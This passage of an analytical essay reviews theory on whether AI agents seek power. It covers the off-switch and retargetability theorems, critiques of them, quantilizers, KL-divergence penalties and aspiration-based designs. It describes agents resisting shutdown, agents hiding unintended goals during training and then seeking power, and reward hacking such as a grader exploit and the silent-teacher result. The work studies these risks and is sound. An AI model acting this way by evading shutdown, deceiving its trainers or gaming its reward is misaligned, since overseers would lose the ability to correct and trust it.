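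*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a more deliberate version. It measures outcomes by several criteria and gives the agent a target region instead of a score to maximise. One could tell the milk robot to bring back between one and two litres, spend between £1 and £3, and return within half an hour. The agent has to make the expected totals fall within the region, and it chooses among the ways of doing so using performance and safety criteria. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would still apply to a target range for a single expected utility, because whether an option falls within the range depends only on that utility. Safety criteria can avoid the theorem if they depend on something else about the options. But then most of the protection comes from those criteria, and somebody has to choose them well.

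### Three ways out, and what they cost

Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results either do not apply or are no cause for concern. In one, the AI's interests are aligned with people's. Their example is a robotic mapmaker, since we would want it to prevent itself from being deactivated. This approach relies on getting the agent's goal right without changing how it makes decisions, and they note that nobody yet understands how to get the goal right for highly intelligent agents.

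Another possibility is that the decision procedure is not retargetable. Their example is a "stubborn" Pac-Man that goes left and dies whatever its parameter is, so it has no tendency to survive. Being unresponsive to goals is not enough, though, because the outcome depends on which behaviour the agent is stuck with. A Pac-Man that always goes for the cherry is just as stubborn, but it always survives.

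An agent that always dies in Pac-Man is of little use, as is a robot that never leaves its cupboard. Turner and Tadepalli point out that people can direct a useful general agent to a range of tasks, and that this flexibility can lead to power-seeking.

The third way out is for the agent to be retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli explain the difference using the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the player can first move up, down, left or right, or jump, and every move except down leads to death. If an agent cares only about which move it makes, and each move has a different reward, then down has the highest reward in a fifth of the possible reassignments. In the rest, the agent makes another move and dies. If it cares instead about where it ends up, it moves down for most goals, because it has to stay alive to reach nearly all the places it could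 end up. Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability over actions less concerning but also less useful in practice. An agent with arbitrary goals about button presses has less reason to stay alive, but it also isn't trying to achieve anything in the game. Rules that forbid a few kinds of act but leave the agent free to pursue a task raise different questions.

### Does better training make agents more retargetable?

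Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that the problem will grow as training methods improve. Here the retargetable procedure is the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy that may seek power. They reward the agent according to what is on the screen after 1,000 steps and ask whether it leaves the first room. Far more screens, with different scores, possessions and surroundings, are possible outside the room than inside it. So an agent that could find the best-rewarded screen would leave the room under most reward functions, and this tendency is stronger the more the outside screens outnumber the inside ones.

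Real training algorithms have to discover those screens by exploring, and some explore better than others. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the reward can make it train a policy that does. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If the algorithm trains a policy that stays in the first room, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards would make it train a policy that leaves to get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 method that is much better at exploring, is probably even more retargetable because it can find and return to a wider range of places.

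From this they speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive *because* changing the reward can move the agent from one kind of outcome to another. In 2022 they thought training agents seemed safe because the agents were not competent enough to learn the complex sequences of actions needed to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes, even though doing so would have been optimal for most reward functions. They predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that seek power for most reward functions. But this prediction relies on two further guesses, that capable trained agents will pursue goals represented inside them and that different rewards will instil different goals. The game provides suggestive evidence about exploration, but little evidence about either guess. They themselves warn that a trained network does not necessarily aim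 at its reward.

The argument that usefulness requires the dangerous kind of retargetability also has a gap. An agent has to be retargetable *between tasks* to be useful, but the definition applies to particular sets of outcomes, and a procedure can be retargetable between some sets and not others. For example, a robot might fetch milk, bread or a newspaper, depending on its instructions, but always stop when its owner presses the off switch. Its instructions can change what it fetches but not whether it stops. As long as people rarely press the switch in the middle of an errand, the robot loses very little usefulness by always stopping.

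The theorem does not rule out such a robot, but if fighting the switch opens up enough copies of the outcomes available after stopping, the robot's decision procedure cannot depend only on expected utility. It would also have to depend on something else about the options, such as whether they involve the switch, how long they keep the robot running or how far they depart from what a person would normally do.

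## How much do the theorems say about agents that will be built?

The theorems show that most variants in a goal's orbit favour power, but developers don't pick an agent's goal at random from an orbit. They train the agent on particular tasks and reward the behaviour they like, so the goals it could plausibly end up with are a small and unusual selection. To conclude that a trained agent will seek power, one needs some account of that selection. One also has to explain why the kind of power-seeking in the theorems is dangerous.

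Turner and colleagues did not claim that their theorems apply to the agents that will be built. They expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. Thorstad argues that the inference from the theorems to such agents fails. He focuses on Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper but expects many of his objections to apply to its successors.

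### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

A proof that an AI system would resist being switched off answers the objection that we could just switch off a system that tried to disempower humanity. It does not show that the system would try to disempower humanity, which Thorstad complains was the claim that needed support.

Thorstad considers how the theorems might support Turner and colleagues' conjecture about gathering resources. An agent that wants to keep its options open may need as many resources as it can get, and may need to stop people from closing its options off. But getting rid of people could also close off options, since the agent would have fewer people to interact with. And an agent can value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power does not necessarily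 destroy its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

The best reply is that one agent's power often comes at the expense of another's. Tarsney describes an exception in which friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each then has complete power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anybody else's. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting her choice only if the others cannot block it. Tarsney finds it plausible that whenever agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's, though he leaves the formal question open.

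An off switch is a clear case of rivalry, since the owner cannot have the power to stop the robot if the robot has the power to keep running anyway. Losing an off switch is much less serious than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that one leads to the other. But people would rely on the off switch if the robot misbehaved in some other way.

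### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems did describe a threat, it might be very easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

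Suppose the robot with an off switch and a thousand rooms could also enter a Dreamland with 9,000 states. It can settle in any of these places, they all have different rewards, and only the long run matters. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in 9,000 of every 10,001 reassignments of the rewards. If the theorems predict behaviour, the robot's makers could solve the problem of power-seeking by telling it about Dreamland.

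One could object that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are much the same. Dreamland would then count as a single outcome and be the best one in only one out of every 1,002 reassignments. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but points out that it gives up the method that produced the original result. If 9,000 states can count as one, the fact that there are a thousand room states and only one off state does not prove much either.

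A defender of the theorems can accept this and instead count how many outcomes differ in value under the goals that people are likely to give an agent. If the goal is to fetch milk, every state in Dreamland is worth the same as being off, because the fridge stays empty. The states outside Dreamland differ in whether there is milk in the fridge. Most useful goals are like this, because they concern the world outside the machine. Dreamland would therefore not attract the agents that people want to build, and any agent it did attract would not do its job. This reply preserves the conclusion that useful agents often have a reason to stay on, but the conclusion now depends on the empirical question of which goals developers choose.

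### What follows from complete ignorance

Gallow and Tarsney both ask how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals, but they make different assumptions about what "knowing nothing" means.

Gallow gives each possible course of the world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent's desires, and assumes that these numbers are random. They are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. A course of the world includes the agent's own choices, so the agent can care about what it does as well as what results.

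Given these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. In a one-off choice between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone, each is therefore equally likely. This matches the earlier example of goals about button presses, which favoured switching off in half of the reassignments.

Biases appear when there are more than two options or several stages. If the utilities of outcomes are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to be middling, while a more certain option is more often the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He proves that each of *n* options has a probability of at least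 1/2^(*n*−1) of being chosen, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four, so we cannot rule out any option, however little power it brings.

There is also a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can pick the better of two outcomes, whereas changing them leaves it with only one. If the values it assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

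The bias towards keeping options open can be strong. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If the values of the prizes come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so an agent that knows all the prizes in advance has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

But this is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the game can last for ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would begin by pulling the trigger with probability 10/11.

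The biases can also conflict, since a choice that leads to more choices often leaves more to chance. In reply to a comment on a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default. An outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

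Gallow also told commenters that objections should target his distribution over desires, and the independence assumption looks like its weakest part. An agent that wants milk in the fridge will value most outcomes with milk above most outcomes without it, but under Gallow's distribution, moving the carton an inch could turn the best outcome into the worst. His coin-toss result is also easy to overinterpret. If ninety-nine out of a hundred plans begin with gathering resources, the remaining plan can have an even chance of beating any given one of the others and still rarely be the best of the hundred.

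### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow. He assumes that every reassignment of a utility function's values is equally likely, that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He does not assume that the values are independent. He calls a feature of situations *weakly* convergent if an agent with a random utility function, choosing between two situations, is at least as likely to pick the one that ranks higher on that feature as the one that ranks lower. The feature is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked situation, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1.

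He compares situations by the lotteries they make available. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 60% chance of milk and a 40% chance of no milk.

| What the more powerful situation offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the other situation's lotteries, and more | More likely than not |
| All the other situation's lotteries, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | Probability 1 |
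| All the other situation's lotteries after some relabelling of outcomes, and more | At least as likely as the alternative |
| The same relabelled lotteries, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | More likely than not |

The second row gives the strongest result because the agent can improve on any lottery it would have chosen in the less powerful situation by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small risk of something bad to reach the more powerful situation. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing capacity can have roughly this effect, though he admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. He also notes that an agent might dislike seizing power so much that it would refuse to do so whatever the benefit, in which case no feature would be absolutely convergent. But if we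 know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to like such acts as to dislike them, so the weaker results might still hold.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and in those cases perhaps none of the four comparisons applies. Tarsney proves that this problem is unavoidable, because no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent will tend to choose. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can veto one outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

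An agent that is easy to please might value nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. The veto is worth 1 to this agent and the boost about 0.92, so it chooses the veto. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. The veto is then worth about 0.11 and the boost 0.25, so it chooses the boost. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

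An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This is worth close to 1 to both agents. Suppose an attempt to get it succeeds with probability *p* and failure is worth 0. If the hard-to-please agent would otherwise get the boost, it makes the attempt whenever *p* is above about 1/4. If the easy-to-please agent can have the veto, it already has everything it wants and never tries. Tarsney makes the same exception more generally, saying that most maximisers will be tempted by near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

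His results are therefore most informative about agents capable enough to have a good chance of gaining such power. They are much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to it and those who try often lose other things they value, such as a quiet private life.

### Goals that training leaves open

Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He considers an agent that values being off at 3, two places on its left at 2, two places on its right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down, but it would go right if the 3 and one of the 1s were swapped. The swap is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Training gives us some information about an agent's goals, so it can help us judge whether that is the case.

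Thorstad doubts that counting rearrangements of an agent's values shows how the agent is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange these values among the four acts make a crime the best option. Yet the number of crimes available did not make him much more likely to grow up a criminal. He expects the same to be true of an intelligent agent with reasonably good training and some capacity to learn values.

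One could reply that Turner and Tadepalli apply their argument to training procedures as well as to finished agents. But this doesn't settle which rearrangements are plausible. People get a lot of feedback about robbery as they grow up. A rearrangement is more plausible when it concerns situations on which the agent has had no feedback.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, turn this idea into a theorem. They replace the set of all reward functions with the *training-compatible goal set*, the set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with that training. When experimenters moved the coin,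 the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the milk robot, trained in one house, arrives in a building it has never seen and finds a button that would switch it off for good. In this model no reward is negative. The robot collects the reward for being off only once, but it can collect a room's reward repeatedly by staying there. If a room is three steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the visits to it together carry 8.1 times the weight of the single visit to the off state. So if pressing the button is optimal, being off must have a higher reward than the room. Swapping the two rewards gives the robot a new goal, under which going to the room is better than pressing the button. The robot visited neither the room nor the off state during training, so the new goal fits its training as well as the old one.

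With *n* such rooms there are *n* such swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument then shows that for each compatible goal that favours accepting shutdown, at least *n* favour avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar express this as a share of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine rooms. As γ approaches 1, more distant rooms qualify and the share can rise.

The stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal and is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. The environment is also assumed to be finite, with no negative rewards and a high discount rate. Finally, the agent is assumed to be unable to get from the new situation back to anywhere it visited during training.

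The off state also has to be new to the robot. If its makers had regularly switched it off during training, swapping the rewards for being off and for being in a room could conflict with what it had learned. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that meets a familiar kind of shutdown in an unfamiliar place.

The assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely is harder to defend. In new levels, the CoinRun agent kept pursuing a simple goal, reaching the end, rather than behaving as if every unseen position had a random value. Likewise, a robot that has learned to put milk in one fridge seems more likely to value having milk in another fridge than to care intensely about an arbitrary room. CoinRun is good evidence that more than one goal can be compatible with training, but it does not show that those goals are equally likely.

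Thorstad accepts that an agent's goals can carry over badly from training to new environments. One agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments by cutting them down too fast. But many of these examples involve very simple systems, and he expects such errors to shrink as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. He adds that a catastrophe would require a very large error, not one like caring slightly too much about green tea. The agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

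*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument that does not depend on random goals. Suppose an agent has a broad goal that its makers did not intend, and it expects them to penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well during training and receive high rewards, which will reinforce the goal behind that behaviour. Once it detects that training is over, it will seek power more directly. If this is right, training can strengthen power-seeking goals as well as fail to exclude them. But the argument assumes the agent already has such a goal and understands that people are supervising it. It explains how the goal could survive training, and leaves the goal's origin to a separate argument.

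### What a structural remedy has to do

None of these arguments shows how often trained agents will have goals that favour seizing power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Changing how agents make decisions can therefore be justified even if power-seeking isn't the default, provided the harm would be severe. But the less likely power-seeking is, the less of an agent's usefulness is worth giving up to prevent it.

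The remedy has to work for the goals that training is likely to produce, such as fetching milk, earning money or curing a disease, and for near misses like collecting keys instead of opening chests. It doesn't have to work for every goal in an orbit. If it failed only for robots that valued one arbitrary room above everything else, that would hardly matter, because no sensible training process is likely to produce them. A design could look safe when averaged over all the variants of a goal and still fail for most of the likely ones, because they give the agent something to do that it cannot do once it is off.

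The agent also has to learn the remedy in training. If a robot is trained in one house, "stop when someone presses the button" and "stop when someone presses the button in this house" produce the same behaviour there, just as running to the coin and running to the end of the level did in CoinRun's training levels. A robot that learned the second rule would pass every test its makers ran in that house. They would have to test it in places it had never seen, and in situations where it had more to gain from ignoring the button than it had in training.

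## Can an agent be limited to mild departures from ordinary behaviour?

People fetch milk, trade shares and treat diseases every day and very rarely cause a catastrophe. An agent that only copied them would be about as safe and as useful as they are. Several designs are meant to make the agent more useful by letting it depart from ordinary behaviour by a limited amount.

### How a quantilizer chooses

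Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. A quantilizer has a utility function, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution D, which gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to follow it. It chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the plans in the base distribution by expected utility.
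2. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until their base probabilities add up to *q*.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A plan *a* above the cut is therefore chosen with probability D(*a*)/*q*, and a plan below it with probability 0. If a plan straddles the cut, only the part of its probability above the cut counts. One could approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing a thousand plans from the base distribution, keeping the ten best, and picking one at random. Training a system to choose this way directly is harder, and a participant in a discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

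Suppose the milk robot's owner would go only to the corner shop 50% of the time, go only to the supermarket 30% of the time, and be ready to try both 19.99% of the time. The remaining 0.01% of the time, the owner would take the neighbour's milk. The first three plans have expected utilities of 0.6, 0.72 and 0.85, as before. Taking the neighbour's milk scores 0.95, because the robot's makers forgot to count theft as bad.

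| *q* | Chance of taking the neighbour's milk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.85 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.95 |

With *q* = 1 the robot imitates its owner, and with a small enough *q* it maximises over the plans its owner might follow. Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 makes theft ten times as likely and raises expected utility by less than 0.001. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes *q* as a risky setting, because lowering it seems to improve performance while the danger grows, until the design fails, possibly suddenly.

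### The cost bound

No plan is ever more than 1/*q* times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which can be zero but not negative, and let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer picks *a*. Then

Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If one in a million plans from the base distribution is catastrophic and *q* is 0.01, the risk of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if all the catastrophic plans are in the top 1%.

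The designers do not need to know which plans are harmful, or even what the harm would be. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that satisfy the bound. All the harm might come from a single plan, so a strategy that is safe against every possible harm can give no plan more than 1/*q* times its base probability. The most useful strategy within this limit gives the best plans as much probability as it allows, as a quantilizer does.

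The bound covers any kind of power-seeking that is rare in the base distribution. If hardly anyone would seize a power station to get an errand done, a quantilizer with a moderate *q* is unlikely to do so either. The bound also covers building a maximiser and handing over the errand, since that is another plan. But people often save money, keep their options open and hold on to their jobs, and the bound does not stop a quantilizer from doing the same.

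### Harms that come with benefits

The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution's harm, and ordinary plans might do a lot of harm that is offset by equal benefits. Suppose half of all base plans have an unnoticed side effect worth +100 and the other half have one worth −100. Imitating the base distribution does no net harm on average. But if the plans with the bad side effect also score highest on the stated goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only those and loses 100 on average. The bound gives little protection here because it allows twice the base distribution's expected harm, which is 50.

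Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the part of the true goal that the designers left out can make plans much worse than they look but not much better. If that part can make plans much better but only slightly worse, either pure imitation or pure maximising gives a better guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

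Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the stated reward differed from the true score. One game rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, although the designers wanted it to hop along without falling. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for ever. The quantilizers, which learned from human play, got better true scores than the maximisers in all three games.

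The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks that approximated one from a few hundred to a few thousand examples of play.

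### Many decisions

A risk of one in ten thousand is small for a single decision, but it accumulates over many. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 separate decisions, and one in a million plans in the base distribution is catastrophic each time. Always following the base distribution would carry about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise that to about 63%.

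If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total expected harm is still at most 1/*q* times the base's. But some harms depend on a combination of decisions. For example, an agent might either buy or sell a share every minute, with a base distribution that tosses a coin. One particular sequence of 20 trades would crash the market, and the coin produces it about one time in a million. A quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.5 to each minute always takes the better option. If those options happen to make up the dangerous sequence, the crash is certain, which makes it (1/*q*)²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, not 1/*q* times.

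The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole sequences of trades, so that the original bound holds. But this makes it much less useful when the sequences are long. Suppose each minute has one right answer and a coin toss decides each choice. Over 20 minutes, the best 1% of sequences get at least 15 choices right. Over 1,000 minutes, the best 1% get only about 54% right, which is barely better than chance.

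*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* attempts a compromise by assuming that the unknown harm is a penalty that adds up step by step. The agent can then choose well over a long series of steps while keeping expected harm limited. The assumption doesn't hold for the market crash, because no single trade does any harm by itself.

### Why some quantilizers seek power

Turner and Tadepalli's result that quantilizers tend to keep their options open is consistent with the cost bound. The result assumes a base distribution that makes every option equally likely, so in the Pac-Man example, Pac-Man already survives two-thirds of the time under that distribution. The bound still holds, but it places no useful limit on the behaviour it is meant to keep rare, because that behaviour is already common.

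Now suppose the base distribution picks death 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time, and let *q* be 0.5. If death has the highest utility, Pac-Man always dies. If death comes second, the top half consists of 1% fruit and 49% death, so he dies 98% of the time. If death comes last, he still dies 96% of the time. He favours death under all six goals. The theorem does not apply because the choice depends on how common an ending is in the base distribution as well as on its expected utility.

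This Pac-Man is useless. Good players survive most of the time, and so would a quantilizer that used their play as its base distribution. How a quantilizer responds to an off switch also depends on the base distribution. A record of employees who stop work when their manager tells them to would be a fairly safe base, but a record of what people do when someone tries to kill them would not.

### Penalising divergence

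Many developers of language models do something related. They start with a model that predicts text and train it further by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty when it strays from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this further training. The standard measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*))

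The KL divergence of π from ρ is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π ever does something that ρ never does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the KL penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in ways its designers did not want, though some recent work omits the penalty.

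*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows why reward hacking can persist despite the penalty. The best policy under the penalty gives each output *x* a probability proportional to ρ(*x*) × exp(R(*x*)/β), where ρ is the reference policy, R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two images are equally likely under the reference policy, and a faulty reward scores the worse one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained model produces the worse image about 148 (e⁵) times as often as the better one.

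A limit on KL divergence is also looser than the quantilizer's cap. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it gives a one-in-a-million catastrophe a probability of at most 0.01%. Another policy within the same 4.6 nats could give that catastrophe a probability of about 38%, because KL divergence is an average and the policy can concentrate its whole departure from the base distribution on one outcome.

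A heavier penalty can also prevent useful change. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to exploit its grader, and did so 49.8% of the time in one test condition. A heavier penalty suppressed this, but largely by preventing useful change as well, and the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training.

### When the reference is an imitation

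Both quantilizers and divergence penalties need a trustworthy reference distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that could be sampled many times without producing a bad output. The natural alternative is to train a model to predict what people do and use it as the reference, as language-model developers already do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalising an agent for diverging from a model of a person is unreliable when the agent is advanced. A good model gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but it may also give some probability to things the person would never do, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Suppose a guard would never disable an alarm, but a model of the guard gives this a probability of 1/1,000. An agent that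 matches the model will disable the alarm one time in a thousand and receive no penalty, even though its divergence from the guard is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its initial weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more. For every hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Until the event happens, no amount of data can distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first's weight.

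An agent can wait for an event that has not yet occurred and then start maximising its reward. Its total departure from ordinary behaviour is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. The number of extra bits depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extraordinarily slowly.

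The theorem shows that such a policy fits within a modest KL limit. This is dangerous only if getting close to the maximum reward involves something bad, such as taking control of the reward away from people, and the agent is clever enough to find out how. The ideal imitator is impossible to build, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and suggest that real systems may get closer to it as they improve.

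A quantilizer that chose a whole policy at once would be safer here. If the imitator assigned the dangerous policies a total probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose one of them with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The guard would never have followed them, so all of this risk would come from errors in the imitation.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once teacher and student had both fallen silent,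 staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for an agent to guarantee a pattern that would otherwise appear once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who repeatedly said nothing, so they infer that the agent was exploiting the model's uncertainty about people. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour, though the behaviour here was silence, which is very different from seizing power. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple in general.

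The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same divergence of the person. Someone has to be available to help, though the requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

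*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. A KL penalty greatly improved the results with an ordinary reward model, which tends to overrate unfamiliar answers. Training with a pessimistic reward model worked better without the penalty, and the trained model ended up far from its reference policy. This suggests that staying close to a reference can be unnecessary when the reward is cautious enough, at least in ordinary language tasks. It doesn't show what would happen with an agent capable enough to interfere with its reward.

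### Aiming at a target range

Aspiration-based agents instead avoid extremes by aiming to keep expected totals within a target range. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents them as an attempt to do without utility functions.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* gives an algorithm for meeting a target on average. Suppose the milk robot should bring home an average of 1.5 litres. The robot first works out how much milk each action could yield, between 1.8 and 3 litres at the supermarket and between 0 and 1 litre at the corner shop. It then picks an action freely, say the supermarket, and moves its target to the nearest amount available there, 1.8 litres. Since this is too high, it also picks an action that yields too little, the corner shop, with a target of 1 litre. Going to the supermarket with probability 5/8 and to the corner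 shop with probability 3/8 gives an average of 1.5 litres. The robot picks one at random with these probabilities, adopts the matching target, and repeats the procedure at the next step.

When the target covers several quantities, the agent uses a set of reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target region, as the corners of a triangle surround a point inside it. The paper proves that the agent's own expected totals then fall within the region. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent knows and fully observes, in which no state occurs twice. Numerical experiments support the paper's conjecture about how quickly the agent can find suitable reference policies.

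The guarantee covers only the average. The robot in the example never brings home 1.5 litres, and a robot that brought 3 litres half the time and none the other half would also meet the target. The designers can also ask for low variance.

An agent of this kind has less reason to seek power than a maximiser, because it gains nothing by exceeding its target. But it still has to become powerful if only a very powerful agent could reach that target. Even when the target is modest, the agent, like a satisficer, has no reason to avoid power.

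The paper suggests some safety criteria for the agent's free choices but proves nothing about them. One is to avoid states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or wanted to. Another is to stay close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people, measured by KL divergence. The paper also suggests that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That is plausible only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, and they were not rare in the example of the robot with the bank card.

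### The ceiling on performance

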